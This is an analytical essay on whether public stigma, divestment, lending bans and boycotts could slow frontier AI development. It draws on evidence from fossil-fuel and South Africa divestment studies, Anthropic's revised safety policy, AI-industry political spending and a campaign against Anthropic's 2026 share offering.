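Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, made the most ambitious case for stigma in a 2023 contest entry on how likely developers were to build artificial general intelligence by 2043. He argued that forecasters focus on the technical difficulty and assume that developers will keep getting more money and staff, but that a moral backlash could cut off both. He expected lost jobs, disgust at sexual uses, and violence to turn people against AI. He thought unemployed lawyers and accountants would be especially effective opponents because they are educated and politically active and would have plenty of free time.

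Miller thought recruits would be the easiest group to influence. AI researchers are used to admiration, unlike scholars in fields such as behaviour genetics, where those who remain after decades of hostility are people who can bear it. If their work embarrassed their parents and put off potential partners, many AI researchers would move to computer games or cybersecurity, where they could still earn a good salary. Funders would feel similar pressure. Ethical funds could add AI to the industries they avoid, and families that manage inherited wealth might not want to finance something that could endanger their grandchildren. Because moral disgust spreads by association, a large company might also close or sell a small AI laboratory that was damaging the whole firm's reputation.

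He expected the disgust to spread to the laboratories' business partners, including cloud-computing providers, banks, law firms and caterers. Lawmakers would then find it easier to act. Governments agreed to ban chemical weapons after the First World War had made people revile them, and to ban human cloning after it had become taboo in the 1990s. In the United States, the stigma around cannabis faded first, and many states then legalised the drug.

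By 2026, part of this forecast had come true. Miller had expected job losses to cause a backlash within five to twenty years, and audiences were booing AI executives within three years. But AI companies were still attracting investment. It was also more plausible in 2023 that a company would sell its AI laboratory to protect its reputation than in 2026, when AI-related companies made up nearly half the value of the main American share index.

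In later exchanges with critics, Miller argued that a law against developing superhuman AI would fail unless people already thought the work was wrong. Enforcement depends on police officers and soldiers who are willing to use force against rich and determined people, and he thought they would refuse unless they believed in the rule. Stigma would also help expose violations, because friends and colleagues would report anyone who broke the law. This argument is persuasive for a worldwide ban that developers had strong reasons to evade, but less so for milder measures. Governments collect taxes and enforce building codes without stigmatizing accountants and builders, and they could probably make AI companies report their training runs in the same way.

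Katja Grace's 2022 essay describes gentler norms, like the one against wearing Victorian dress. She lists technologies that safety or ethical concerns have held back despite their likely value, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and human cloning. She also points out that researchers who believe AI might kill them have a selfish reason not to build it. If so, campaigners might achieve more by convincing researchers of the danger than by shaming them. But this would do little to stop those who think the danger is small or that somebody else will build the technology anyway.

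### Objections

Miller's critics doubted that ordinary disapproval would be enough to slow AI. One argued that only a nearly universal stigma, like the one against incest, could slow it seriously. Cryptocurrency and gene editing have both provoked outrage, but each has a large community that doesn't share it and keeps working. Pornography is an even harder case for Miller, because many people look down on the industry, yet it is large and profitable and has no trouble hiring software engineers.

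Miller replied that a few performers with a camera can make pornography, whereas advanced AI takes huge sums of money, skilled staff, cloud computing and long leases on property. A developer who needs so many partners gives campaigners many places to apply pressure. This is a good answer to the comparison, but some of those partners, such as caterers and law firms, are easy to replace. A leading chip supplier is hard to replace, but it earns a great deal from AI and has little reason to stop selling to developers. Critics added that cybercrime is illegal and despised, yet thrives in countries whose governments tolerate it. They also worried that stigma would leave AI to the people who cared least about public opinion.

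High pay makes stigma easier to bear. If researchers would stay at an unpopular laboratory only for 30 per cent more money, and their salaries make up a tenth of its budget, its costs rise by only 3 per cent. These figures are again invented, but a company that spends heavily on computing can afford to compensate its staff for being disliked. Stigma would hurt the company more if some of its best people wouldn't stay for any salary. A number of talented programmers who worry about human extinction already refuse to make AI more capable, which is some evidence that such people exist. But laboratories will need them less as AI takes over more of the research.

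AI's usefulness also protects its makers from stigma. Critics noted that human cloning offered uncertain benefits to a few people, while AI promises profits in almost every industry, and that governments may come to regard it as essential to national security. Miller answered that once people despise a field, they stop believing in its promised benefits, as he thinks happened to research on intelligence and behaviour genetics. But most people had never used anything that came out of those fields. Someone who relies on a program at work every day is much harder to persuade that it is worthless. They may well condemn the company that makes it and keep using it, just as people buy petrol from oil companies they dislike.

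Another critic worried that the movement was still too small to call AI developers evil. The accusation forces bystanders to decide whether the developers or their accusers are the bad people, and a small movement will usually lose that contest. In parts of India where most people are vegetarian, disapproval does seem to deter meat-eating, but militant vegans elsewhere have mainly damaged their own standing. Miller replied that opponents of reckless AI development are already a majority but don't know it. One American survey gives him some support: 55 per cent of people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and only 12 per cent disagreed. But agreeing with a survey statement is easy, and Miller's argument depends on what people would do. Far fewer would stop speaking to a neighbour who worked at an AI company. The public also tends to judge the danger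 by what leading AI scientists think, so campaigners who insult those scientists may alienate the people whose testimony would help them most.

It could also be too late by the time enough people are angry. One supporter of Miller feared that the public would recognise the threat to its jobs only shortly before AI could do those jobs. Workers could then no longer exert pressure by striking.

### Confining stigma to frontier developers

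Some people who favour stigma want to limit it to those responsible for building the most powerful general systems. They would spare engineers who work on self-driving cars, and especially people who work with AI companies to make the technology safer or to stop it. A broad stigma could drive these people away without slowing the most advanced laboratories. It might also fall mainly on the wrong products, since a fake video or a crude chatbot is more likely to cause public outrage than a training run that nobody outside the company has seen.

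Miller largely accepted this and said he had no objection to narrow tools such as self-driving cars or better matchmaking apps. He regretted that there were no good words to distinguish their makers from people trying to build something godlike. Another critic would narrow the target further, to the heads of the companies. Lady Constance Lytton, an English suffragette, wrote warmly of the police officers and prison guards she met and blamed their leaders instead. Blaming only the leaders would make it easier for employees to change sides, but it would also remove the pressure on recruits that Miller was counting on.

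Even supporters of a narrow stigma admit that the public won't apply it exactly where they want. Companies can also blur the distinction between stigmatized and acceptable AI work, because a single general-purpose model may write software, answer medical questions and help design its successor. A developer can therefore truthfully present itself as the maker of a popular and useful product. It can do this with the same product its critics object to, whereas Philip Morris had to buy food companies to improve its reputation.

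## The view that pressure moves AI development elsewhere or backfires

Sceptics accept that campaigners can use stigma to slow a single developer, but they expect the rest of the industry to make up the difference because other companies want to build the same thing. In their view, rivals hire the staff who resign and serve the customers who cancel, and the work moves to other countries or to private owners whom journalists and shareholders can't easily watch. Companies that care about their reputation slow down first and lose influence to those that care less. The sceptics also expect the industry's allies to organise to protect it. If they are right, campaigners could get everything they ask from the company they target and still leave AI advancing as fast as before, but built by less responsible developers.

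### How much of a reduction is left

How far this weakens a campaign depends on leakage, the share of the blocked activity that reappears elsewhere:

net effect = gross reduction × (1 − leakage)

Suppose a campaign leads an AI company to cancel an order for 50,000 chips, and rivals buy 40,000 more than they otherwise would have. Leakage, the share of the reduction that rivals offset, is 80 per cent, and the industry ends up with 10,000 fewer chips. If the rivals saw a chance to overtake the company and bought 60,000 more, leakage would be 120 per cent, and the campaign would have added 10,000 chips to the industry's total.

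Leakage is low when a campaign removes something scarce from the whole industry. If an experienced researcher leaves AI for good, laboratories cannot easily replace them. But scarcity increases leakage when a campaign only removes a buyer. If chipmakers are selling everything they can produce, the chips that one company cancels go to the next company in the queue. Similarly, a researcher who resigns in protest and joins a rival laboratory may not slow the industry at all.

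Leakage also falls when pressure affects every supplier at once, because nobody is left to step in. Something similar happened in Texas in 2021, when the state stopped its cities from contracting with banks that had certain environmental and social policies. Five of the largest underwriters, the banks that sell cities' bonds to investors, left the state. Other banks replaced them, but fewer were competing for the cities' business. *Gas, Guns, and Governments* (2023) estimated that Texan borrowers would pay an extra $300 million to $500 million in interest as a result, on the $31.8 billion they borrowed over the next eight months. AI developers might also pay more if several large lenders refused them together, though they can look for money in more places than a Texan town can.

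### Rivals at home and in China

Customers are the easiest thing for a rival to pick up. Someone who gives up ChatGPT in protest can switch to another chatbot the same day, and their subscription still pays for AI development. Some sceptics think research ideas are almost as easy to replace. They argue that many designs work, so if Google closed its AI laboratories, Meta or OpenAI would soon make the same advances, and if every American company stopped, a Chinese company would make them.

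The industry's political allies rely on this argument. Leading the Future, a political committee funded by AI investors and executives, wants national rules that help the United States win the race against China. Its spokesman warned against leaving the country's technological future to "extreme ideological gatekeepers", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). People who argue this way usually believe that an American slowdown would barely slow AI development worldwide and that Chinese leadership in AI would be dangerous.

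How much an American slowdown would slow AI development worldwide depends on how far ahead American developers are. Suppose they would reach some capability in January and Chinese developers would reach it in July. If pressure delays the Americans by a year, the Chinese get there first, and the world reaches that capability six months late instead of twelve. However strong the pressure on American developers, it can't delay the world by more than their lead over rivals who work independently.

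But followers don't work entirely independently. They read the leaders' papers, hire the leaders' former employees and train models on the output of their models. If Chinese developers could only copy what Americans had already done, they would be delayed by the full year too. The real delay is probably somewhere in between. It could also change during a long slowdown, since followers with nothing new to copy have more reason to do original research.

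Developers in both countries also need advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Restricting those companies' sales would push much less development elsewhere than boycotting one chatbot would. Chipmakers have little reason to limit their sales voluntarily, so campaigners would first have to persuade governments to do it.

Whether Chinese leadership in AI would be worse depends on what one fears. People who think nobody can yet control very powerful AI have less reason to care which country builds it first, but those who mainly fear a hostile government armed with AI have strong reason to oppose any slowdown that affects only one side.

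### Owners who attract less attention

The shift of activity to less visible owners is easier to measure in factories than in AI. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing?*, studied 888 sales of polluting American plants between 2000 and 2020. They scored the pressure on each company using factors that included its pension-fund shareholders, the politics of its headquarters' location, and its past environmental incidents. When the score rose by one standard deviation, a company became 54 per cent more likely to sell a polluting plant, but only 9 to 31 per cent more likely to close one or reduce its pollution.

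The buyers were under less pressure than the sellers and were more often private companies. After the sales, the combined pollution of buyers and sellers did not fall, but the sellers received better environmental ratings and federal regulators became less likely to take action against them. Many sellers had joint ventures or supply contracts with the buyers, so they could keep using the plants they had sold.

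For these plants, leakage was close to 100 per cent. For the pressure as a whole it was probably lower, because some companies closed plants or cleaned them up. Geoffrey Miller, who made the case for stigmatizing AI, hoped that an embarrassed parent company might close or sell its AI laboratory. The factory sales suggest that selling it would do much less to slow AI development than closing it. However, a laboratory's researchers, unlike a factory, can refuse to work for the new owner, which helps campaigners.

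### Careful companies slow down first

Anthropic's safety policy is the best-known example of a developer deciding not to hold back alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how the company published the first version in September 2023 and promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models became more dangerous. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise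 to pause dangerous AI development*.

The argument also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, and the company acknowledged that the situation it described had not yet arisen. Still, the reasoning is sound for any company that isn't in the lead, because its pause would not change when the most advanced developer reaches the next capability. If the leader paused alone, the delay would last only until the next company caught up. Campaigners who push hardest on the developer most likely to listen may therefore get the least delay for their effort.

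Anthropic's first policy did influence other companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have done so, and says the policies became a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. But those rules mainly require developers to write and publish safety plans, which is less of a burden than stopping work. Anthropic also kept that part of its policy, but dropped the more demanding promise to pause even if other companies did not.

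### When dearer money makes a company behave worse

Pressure might also backfire inside the company it targets. In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, Hartzmark and Shue (2026) studied how companies' emissions change when their cost of capital changes. They ranked companies from 2002 to 2020 by the tons of greenhouse gases they emitted per million dollars of revenue and divided them into five groups. The dirtiest fifth, which included makers of building materials, averaged 1,308 tons, while the cleanest fifth, which included many insurers, averaged about 5.

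When the cost of capital rose by one percentage point, the dirtiest companies emitted 6.2 more tons per million dollars of revenue the following year, while the cleanest hardly changed. Financial distress had a larger effect, adding 40 to 75 tons at dirty companies. Since a company in trouble may pollute more for reasons other than its financing, Hartzmark and Shue also looked for changes in share prices unrelated to business performance. Shares that pay dividends rise in price in years when investors are unusually keen on dividends. In those years, dirty companies with high dividends cut their emissions by 43 tons more than other dirty companies.

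Their explanation is that cleaner equipment costs money now and pays it back slowly. Suppose an old furnace would earn $10 million a year for ever, while a cleaner one would earn $5 million next year and 5 per cent more each year after that. If investors require a return of 10 per cent, each furnace is worth $100 million. If they require 11 per cent, the old one is worth about $91 million and the cleaner one only about $83 million, so the company keeps the old one.

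Hartzmark and Shue take no position on whether ethical investors have raised polluters' cost of capital. Their objection is therefore hard to combine with the view that selling shares barely affects a company. If divestment adds only 0.44 basis points to the cost of capital, as Berk and van Binsbergen calculated, a polluter would emit only about 0.03 more tons per million dollars of revenue.

The result also measures emissions per dollar of revenue, and the 6.2-ton increase is less than half a per cent of the dirty companies' average. If more expensive financing shrank such a company by more than that, its total emissions would fall. Hartzmark and Shue accept that raising polluters' costs is not counterproductive for someone who only wants the industry to shrink. Campaigners who want less AI development are in much the same position.

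Hartzmark and Shue found that companies generally cut long-lived investment when capital became more expensive. An AI company's slowest investments to pay off include data centres and large training runs, which advance the technology, so more expensive capital should slow AI progress. But safety research also pays off late, if at all. A laboratory short of cash might cut it and rush its existing models to market. The campaign would then have gained time but reduced the safety work that the time was meant for. Hartzmark and Shue's evidence is about greenhouse gases, so it doesn't show which budget an AI company would cut first.

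Campaigners could reduce this danger by treating careful developers better than careless ones. Ethical funds gave polluters almost no reward for improving, and instead bought more shares in clean companies that made large percentage cuts in emissions. Yet Travelers, an insurer, would have saved less carbon by eliminating all its 2021 emissions than Martin Marietta, a building materials supplier, would have saved by cutting its own by 1 per cent. If campaigners condemn every AI developer equally, they likewise give none of them a reason to be more careful.

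### The target's allies organise

The campaign against fossil fuels provoked a strong political reaction in the United States. Between 2020 and 2026, states enacted 118 laws against ESG practices and 37 in favour of them, according to Ballotpedia's *States enact 14 ESG-related bills in 2026* (2026). Many of the anti-ESG laws require public pension funds to consider only financial returns. Others stop states from doing business with companies that boycott certain industries. *Texas Judge Strikes Down Anti-ESG “Boycott” Law* (Duckworth, Huber and Pierce, 2026) describes an early example, a 2021 law that barred Texan public bodies from investing in or hiring financial firms that the state comptroller judged to be boycotting energy companies. A federal judge ruled it unconstitutional in February 2026, partly because it could punish people for advocating against fossil fuels. Texas planned to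 appeal, and other states had already copied the law.

Some of the world's largest investors retreated. BlackRock told clients that it was leaving Net Zero Asset Managers, an alliance of investment firms committed to cutting emissions, partly because membership had "subjected us to legal inquiries from various public officials". The alliance suspended its work in January 2025 and returned in February 2026 with more than 250 members, according to Insurance Journal's *T. Rowe Among Signatories to Resurrected Net Zero Alliance* (2026). It previously had about 330, and Manifest, a British corporate-governance adviser, noted that none of the world's nine largest asset managers had returned. Goldberg, Mann and Ismael's *Winter 2026 ESG Investing Quarterly Update* (2026) reports that the alliance had also dropped its 2050 timeline.

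In the same month, Vanguard agreed to pay $29.5 million to settle a lawsuit by 13 states. The states had accused it, BlackRock and State Street of using their shares in coal companies to reduce coal production. Kelley Drye's *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit* (2026) lists Vanguard's promises, which include not threatening to sell shares to influence a company and not submitting shareholder proposals. Economists who doubt that selling shares works usually recommend shareholder pressure instead, but Vanguard has given up much of its power to do either. *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that in November a judge narrowed the case against the other two firms but let part of it continue. *How BlackRock Became Texas’ Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) reports that BlackRock had by then regained the favour of Texas's Republican leaders while investing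 in data centres and the gas plants that power them.

Politicians contributed to the retreat, but so did the public's declining enthusiasm for climate action, which Insurance Journal attributes to inflation and worries about energy supplies. Some of what the movement had built survived the reaction. The European arms of State Street, T. Rowe Price and Wellington all joined the revived alliance. No such alliance existed before late 2020, so 250 members with weaker promises may still be a gain. Vanguard's settlement is closer to a backfire, because it restricts what the firm can do in future.

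AI investors and executives also organised. Leading the Future's donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The committee spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterm elections, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. It spent about $8 million opposing Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, who lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Its strategists planned advertisements about subjects such as immigration and the economy, sometimes without mentioning AI. Such advertisements may win elections, but they do little to make AI more popular.

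This spending also provoked a reaction. Public First, which supports stricter regulation, spent more than $63 million. After Bores lost, OpenAI employees protested so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future. Much of the opposition's money also came from the AI industry, with Anthropic providing half of the $80 million that Public First's political committee had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First's, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, who then backed state AI regulation that its donors opposed.

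Industries lobby whether or not anyone protests against them, so only the extra spending that a campaign provokes counts as a backfire. Leading the Future's donors seem to have reacted mainly to proposed laws, and there is little sign that boycotts or stigma prompted them. They have a large advantage in Congress, where blocking a law is easier than passing one. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so the industry can lose the public argument and still prevent federal regulation if 41 senators take its side. But the same rule makes it hard for the industry to pass the single national law it wants in place of state laws.

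## Does pressure make money scarcer or dearer?

If a campaign makes money more expensive for a company, the company's share price should fall when investors hear about the campaign. If it makes money scarcer, the company should raise less from new shares and loans. Researchers have tested the effect on share prices far more often, because stock exchanges publish prices every day and banks keep most of their lending terms private.

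### How an event study works

An event study compares a share's price move around an announcement with the move expected from the wider market. The researcher starts with a period before the announcement and measures how the share usually moved with the market. Suppose an oil company's shares moved by 1.2 per cent whenever the market moved by 1 per cent. If the market falls by 0.5 per cent on the day of the announcement, the expected return on the shares is −0.6 per cent. If they actually fall by 1.6 per cent, the remaining −1 per cent is the abnormal return:

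abnormal return = actual return − expected return

The researcher adds up the abnormal returns over a few days, called the window, and averages the totals over many companies and announcements.

News can leak early, and investors may need time to digest it, so most windows open before the announcement and close some days after it. But a longer window also includes more unrelated news. If a share's abnormal return typically varies by 1.5 per cent a day, its random drift is about 2.6 per cent over three days (1.5 × √3) and about 14.5 per cent over 93 days. An effect of half a per cent is very hard to detect in that much noise.

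Averaging over many companies helps less when their share prices move together. If the oil price drops on the day of an announcement, the shares of 40 oil companies will fall together, and a test that treats them as 40 independent observations will overstate the evidence that the announcement caused the fall. An event study also misses whatever investors already expected. If they thought a law was 90 per cent likely to pass, its passage should move prices by only a tenth of its full effect.

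### South Africa

Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, applied the method to the boycott of apartheid South Africa. According to TIAS's *South Africa boycott was not as (financially) effective as perceived* (2008), they examined ten political events between March 1985 and October 1986, as well as announcements by companies that were leaving the country. They found little discernible effect on the banks and corporations that did business there, or on South Africa's own financial markets. They attributed this to the companies having very little business in South Africa to lose.

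That explanation makes the result a poor guide to AI, because a bank could close its Johannesburg branch and carry on much as before, while an AI laboratory that stopped developing AI would be giving up its whole business.

*Market reaction to fossil fuel divestment announcements* reviews seven studies of companies that withdrew from South Africa during the same boycott. Their shares rose on the news in one study, fell in three, and showed no clear effect in the other three, including the one by Teoh and colleagues. The researchers measured share prices over different periods, one as long as 41 days, and looked at different stages of the campaign. Even a clear fall would have been ambiguous, because investors might have disliked seeing a company give in to protesters. They would then have been penalising companies for leaving South Africa, whereas the campaigners wanted to penalise companies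 for staying.

### 116 fossil-fuel announcements

*Market reaction to fossil fuel divestment announcements* also includes its own event study of 116 announcements made between 2014 and 2019 by investors such as Norway's sovereign wealth fund and the Church of England. It measures their effect on the share prices of 51 coal, oil and gas companies listed in the United States. On average, the shares did worse than the market in every window, and the gap grew as the window got longer. The last column of this table divides each result by the number of trading days in the window.

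| Window | Average abnormal return | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the announcement | −0.07% | −0.07% |
| 2 days before to 2 days after | −0.35% | −0.07% |
| 2 days before to 30 days after | −3.53% | −0.11% |
| 2 days before to 60 days after | −5.19% | −0.08% |
| 2 days before to 90 days after | −5.47% | −0.06% |

The study suggests that investors may have needed time to absorb the news. But these companies' shares did no worse on the day of an announcement than on an ordinary day in the next four months, which looks more like a steady decline in the industry than a reaction to particular events. The long windows also overlap. Investors made an announcement about every 18 days, so the 90 trading days after each one include about seven more. There is some evidence of a reaction, since the shares had beaten the market by about 0.3 per cent in the eight trading days before the shorter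 windows open. The announcements may therefore have hurt the shares, but probably by much less than 5 per cent.

The oil price mattered more than anything about the announcements. Over five days, the shares fell by about 0.42 per cent for every 1 per cent fall in the price of oil. A statistical model with the oil price, year, company type and kind of pledge explained 14 per cent of the variation in abnormal returns, but only 5 per cent without the oil price.

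Over five days, shares did 0.7 percentage points better after announcements by large investors than after announcements by small ones. If selling pressure were lowering the share prices, they should have fallen most after announcements by the largest investors. The difference reversed in the longest window the researchers tested for this comparison, so it may be chance. Either way, it doesn't support the idea that the amount of money withdrawn determines the effect.

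### Ireland's 72 million euros

Marco Becht, Anete Pajuste and Anna Toniolo argue in *Voice Through Divestment* that the amount divested hardly matters, because an announcement affects investors who have no intention of divesting for moral reasons. Their main example is the Irish parliament's vote on 26 January 2017 for a bill to make the country's strategic investment fund sell its fossil-fuel shares, which it approved again on 12 July 2018. In the seven trading days around the first vote, shares in the 40 American companies with the largest coal, oil and gas reserves did 3.4 per cent worse than expected, a combined loss of about $31 billion. Around the second vote, they did 4.1 per cent worse, a loss of about $21 billion.

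Ireland had far too little to sell to cause losses on that scale. The fund held 72 million euros' worth of fossil-fuel investments, in 38 companies around the world, compared with the estimate of 300 million given in *What Ireland's Fossil Fuel Divestment Bill Means for Global Climate Action* (Lahn and Bhardwaj, 2018). It owned 21,350 of ExxonMobil's 4.3 billion shares. Becht's 2025 slides, *Shareholders and Divestment Decisions*, put the fund's stake in the 40 American companies he tested at only about 11 million euros, spread over 16 of them.

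The researchers think investors revised their view of political risk. If a national parliament was willing to condemn fossil fuels, stricter climate laws were probably coming, and any company that emitted a lot of carbon was worth less. If so, the news should also have hurt polluters whose shares Ireland was not selling. The researchers examined a third group of companies, including cement makers, airlines and electric utilities, and found that these did 1.7 per cent worse than expected around the 2018 vote.

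A drop in the oil price is a simpler explanation for much of the 2018 fall. On 11 July, the day before the vote, American crude lost about 5 per cent of its price after Libya said it would reopen its export ports. Based on the relationship found in the study of 116 announcements, that alone would have lowered fossil-fuel shares by about 2.1 per cent, or two-thirds of the 3.1 per cent that the 40 companies lost in the three days around the vote. This is a rough estimate, but *Voice Through Divestment* calculates expected returns from a world share index without adjusting for the oil price.

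Cheaper oil doesn't explain the fall in cement shares, and it should have helped airlines. But the American government had published plans on the evening of 10 July for tariffs on another $200 billion of Chinese goods, and the third group also includes metal and chemical companies, which have a lot to lose from a trade war. In 2017 the third group rose by 0.2 per cent over the seven-day window in which the fossil-fuel companies fell by 3.4 per cent, although it fell over three days.

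By July 2018, investors had also had almost 18 months' warning that the parliament supported the bill. Inside Climate News' *Ireland Set to Divest from Fossil Fuels* reported that it still had to pass the upper house, where campaigners expected no difficulty. Other investors made announcements that week too, including the Church of England on 9 July and Queens' College, Cambridge, on 11 July. Even if divestment news did move prices, Ireland may not have been the only cause.

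### The most talked-about days

Two votes in one country are limited evidence, so the researchers also picked 25 days between 2014 and 2021 when talk of fossil-fuel divestment spread unusually widely on Twitter. In the three days around each, the American companies that campaigners had targeted did 0.9 per cent worse than expected. Other fossil-fuel companies did 0.4 per cent worse, and the third group, the other heavy emitters, did 0.2 per cent worse. Companies with top marks for their climate policies were hardly affected.

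As a check, the researchers repeated the exercise for 18 days when hardly anyone mentioned divestment. The targeted companies did about as well as expected, which supports the theory. But the other fossil-fuel companies did 1.03 per cent worse than expected over the seven-day periods around the quiet days and 1.01 per cent worse around the busy ones, so their fall seems to have had nothing to do with the publicity.

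The evidence for a change in political risk is weaker still. Fossil-fuel shares could fall for many reasons, so the evidence depends on the third group, whose small losses disappeared within a month. Outside the United States and Canada, that group's shares rose slightly in the three-day window. In Australia, shares in both that group and the untargeted fossil-fuel companies rose over seven days. The researchers suggest that investors trusted Australia's powerful fossil-fuel lobby to prevent new laws, but admit that they studied too few companies to be sure.

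The average of 0.9 per cent also gives a small coal company the same weight as ExxonMobil. Together, the targeted companies lost about $3.5 billion around each event. If each had fallen by 0.9 per cent, they would have been worth only about $370 billion in total, but ExxonMobil alone was worth $354 billion at the end of 2017. The largest companies must therefore have fallen by much less than the average.

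The public version of the paper dates from July 2023. Becht has since described an updated analysis that used language models to sort hundreds of thousands of tweets. In ECGI's *Divestment*, he reports that the largest price falls followed announcements by the Vatican, a group of 12 cities and the actor Leonardo DiCaprio. He takes this as evidence that publicity matters more than money. It could also be noise, because some of a few dozen events will coincide with bad days for oil. DiCaprio can attract attention, but he seems unlikely to have changed investors' forecasts of climate law more than the Irish parliament did.

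### From a share price to the cost of capital

Even a real fall in a share price may have little effect on what a company can afford to build. Assuming, as before, that shareholders wait an average of 25 years for their payouts, a lasting fall of 0.9 per cent adds about 4 basis points to the cost of capital, and the 4.1 per cent fall around the Irish vote would add about 16. An extra 16 basis points might matter to a project that was barely worth building, but only if none of the fall came from cheaper oil. Investors may also pay less for a share because they expect lower profits, without demanding a higher return, and in that case the cost of capital hasn't changed.

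Long-lasting disapproval may have a larger effect than any one announcement. *Market reaction to fossil fuel divestment announcements* cites research by Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk (2009), who found that companies in "sinful" industries such as tobacco had to offer higher returns because so many investors avoided them. The findings on carbon conflict. *Voice Through Divestment* cites one study in which investors demanded higher returns from heavy emitters and another in which clean companies had higher returns, perhaps because concern about the climate rose faster than investors had expected. The tobacco result is more encouraging for AI's critics, but many investors had avoided those shares for decades, and tobacco companies could still finance cigarette production.

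### Loans and other new money

A company may struggle to replace a bank that refuses to lend, because a new lender must learn what the old one learned over years about the company's finances and managers before it can set a price. In *Can Finance Save the World?* (2023), Daniel Green and Boris Vallee examined banks that had adopted policies against lending to coal companies. Coal companies whose regular banks had strict policies borrowed less than those whose banks did not, and they were more likely to close coal-fired power plants. Since both groups were in the same declining industry, falling demand for coal is less likely to explain the difference.

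This is some of the best evidence that financial pressure can reduce an industry's activity. The banks withheld new money from companies that depended on them, and other lenders didn't fully replace it. A coal company also has few other ways to raise money, because shareholders have little interest in buying new shares in a shrinking business.

The evidence on oil and gas is more mixed. Cojoianu, Ascui and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Fossil Fuel Divestment Movement Impact New Oil and Gas Fundraising?*, compared 33 countries between 2000 and 2015. In countries where institutions had made more divestment pledges, domestic oil and gas companies raised less new money, although the link was weaker where governments subsidised fossil fuels heavily. But banks in countries with more pledges and stricter environmental policies provided more finance to oil and gas companies abroad. Some money apparently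 moved to places where campaigners had less influence. The study can't show how much of the change the pledges caused, since a country that turns against oil may produce both more pledges and fewer oil projects.

AI developers could probably replace a reluctant bank more easily than coal companies could, because their revenues are growing and they can raise money from shareholders and business partners as well as lenders. Lenders did become more cautious about AI in 2026, and borrowing rates rose, but Arab News' *Anthropic surges in market debut after biggest IPO on record* attributes this to the scale of the industry's spending. The effect on a developer's budget is the same whether its lenders are afraid of losing money or ashamed of the business. But shame might persist even if AI companies make enough profit for the fear of losses to fade.

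### The call to boycott Anthropic

Anthropic's preparations for an initial public offering gave campaigners a chance to test a boycott of new funding. Action Network's petition *STOP Funding All AI IPOs & NO AI Bailouts* asked banks, institutional investors and the managers of public funds to stay out of the offering, pause all investment in AI and data centres, and promise not to rescue AI companies with taxpayers' or pensioners' money. It addressed the heads of JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs by name. Its sponsors included Stop Funding Billionaires, the American Association of University Professors and Americans for Financial Reform.

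On 18 November, the day before trading began, a separate group, the San Francisco nonprofit Center for AI Safety, made a more directly moral appeal. It published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. The statement accused the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning others of the danger. The physicist Max Tegmark, who signed it, urged would-be investors to think twice, according to Combs (2026), in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*. The economist Oliver Hart also signed. He co-wrote *Exit versus Voice*, which found that voting usually does more good than selling. That paper leaves out the effect of a public campaign on people's opinions, so he was not necessarily contradicting himself.

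Anthropic's public offering was the largest in history. The company had planned to sell 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each but sold 956 million at $83, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut*. Its founders sold another 24 million. A private sale of $26 billion in shares to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia brought the total to $107.3 billion. About $2 billion of that went to the founders, leaving the company with roughly $105 billion before fees. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that the shares rose 17 per cent to $97.17 on the first day of trading.

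A few days before the sale, investors had ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer. Even after Anthropic added more shares, investors would have had to cancel over four-fifths of those orders before any shares went unsold. The orders overstate real demand, because investors often order more than they want when they expect to receive only part of it. But bankers had warned some buyers that they would get fewer shares than they hoped for. If a pension fund had withdrawn for moral reasons, its shares would have gone to one of those buyers, and Anthropic would have received the same amount of money.

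A boycott might still have lowered the price. An event study cannot test this, because a company that has never traded has no past returns from which to calculate an expected one. The cost-of-capital formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. If investors with 2 per cent of all wealth had stayed away, Anthropic's cost of capital might have risen by about 2 basis points, lowering the share price by some 46 cents and the proceeds by $440 million. Anthropic gave up far more, about $13.6 billion, by selling shares at $83 that closed at $97.17 the next day. That was not necessarily a mistake, since early buyers in share offerings often make such gains, but it shows that the company would hardly have noticed a boycott of that size.

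Investors also bought Anthropic's shares in a bad month for technology companies. The Nasdaq had fallen more than 11 per cent since early October, and estimates of Anthropic's value had ranged from $1.1 trillion to $2 trillion before the sale, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Investors knew about the public's hostility, too, because Anthropic had warned them of it in its prospectus. OpenAI postponed its offering until 2027, but the fall in technology shares is a more likely reason than the petition.

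The money from the offering will probably speed up AI development. Arab News reports that Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power require it to spend $70 billion in the next 12 months. The offering raised enough to cover about a year and a half of spending at that rate without more borrowing.

### Moral objections and worries about price

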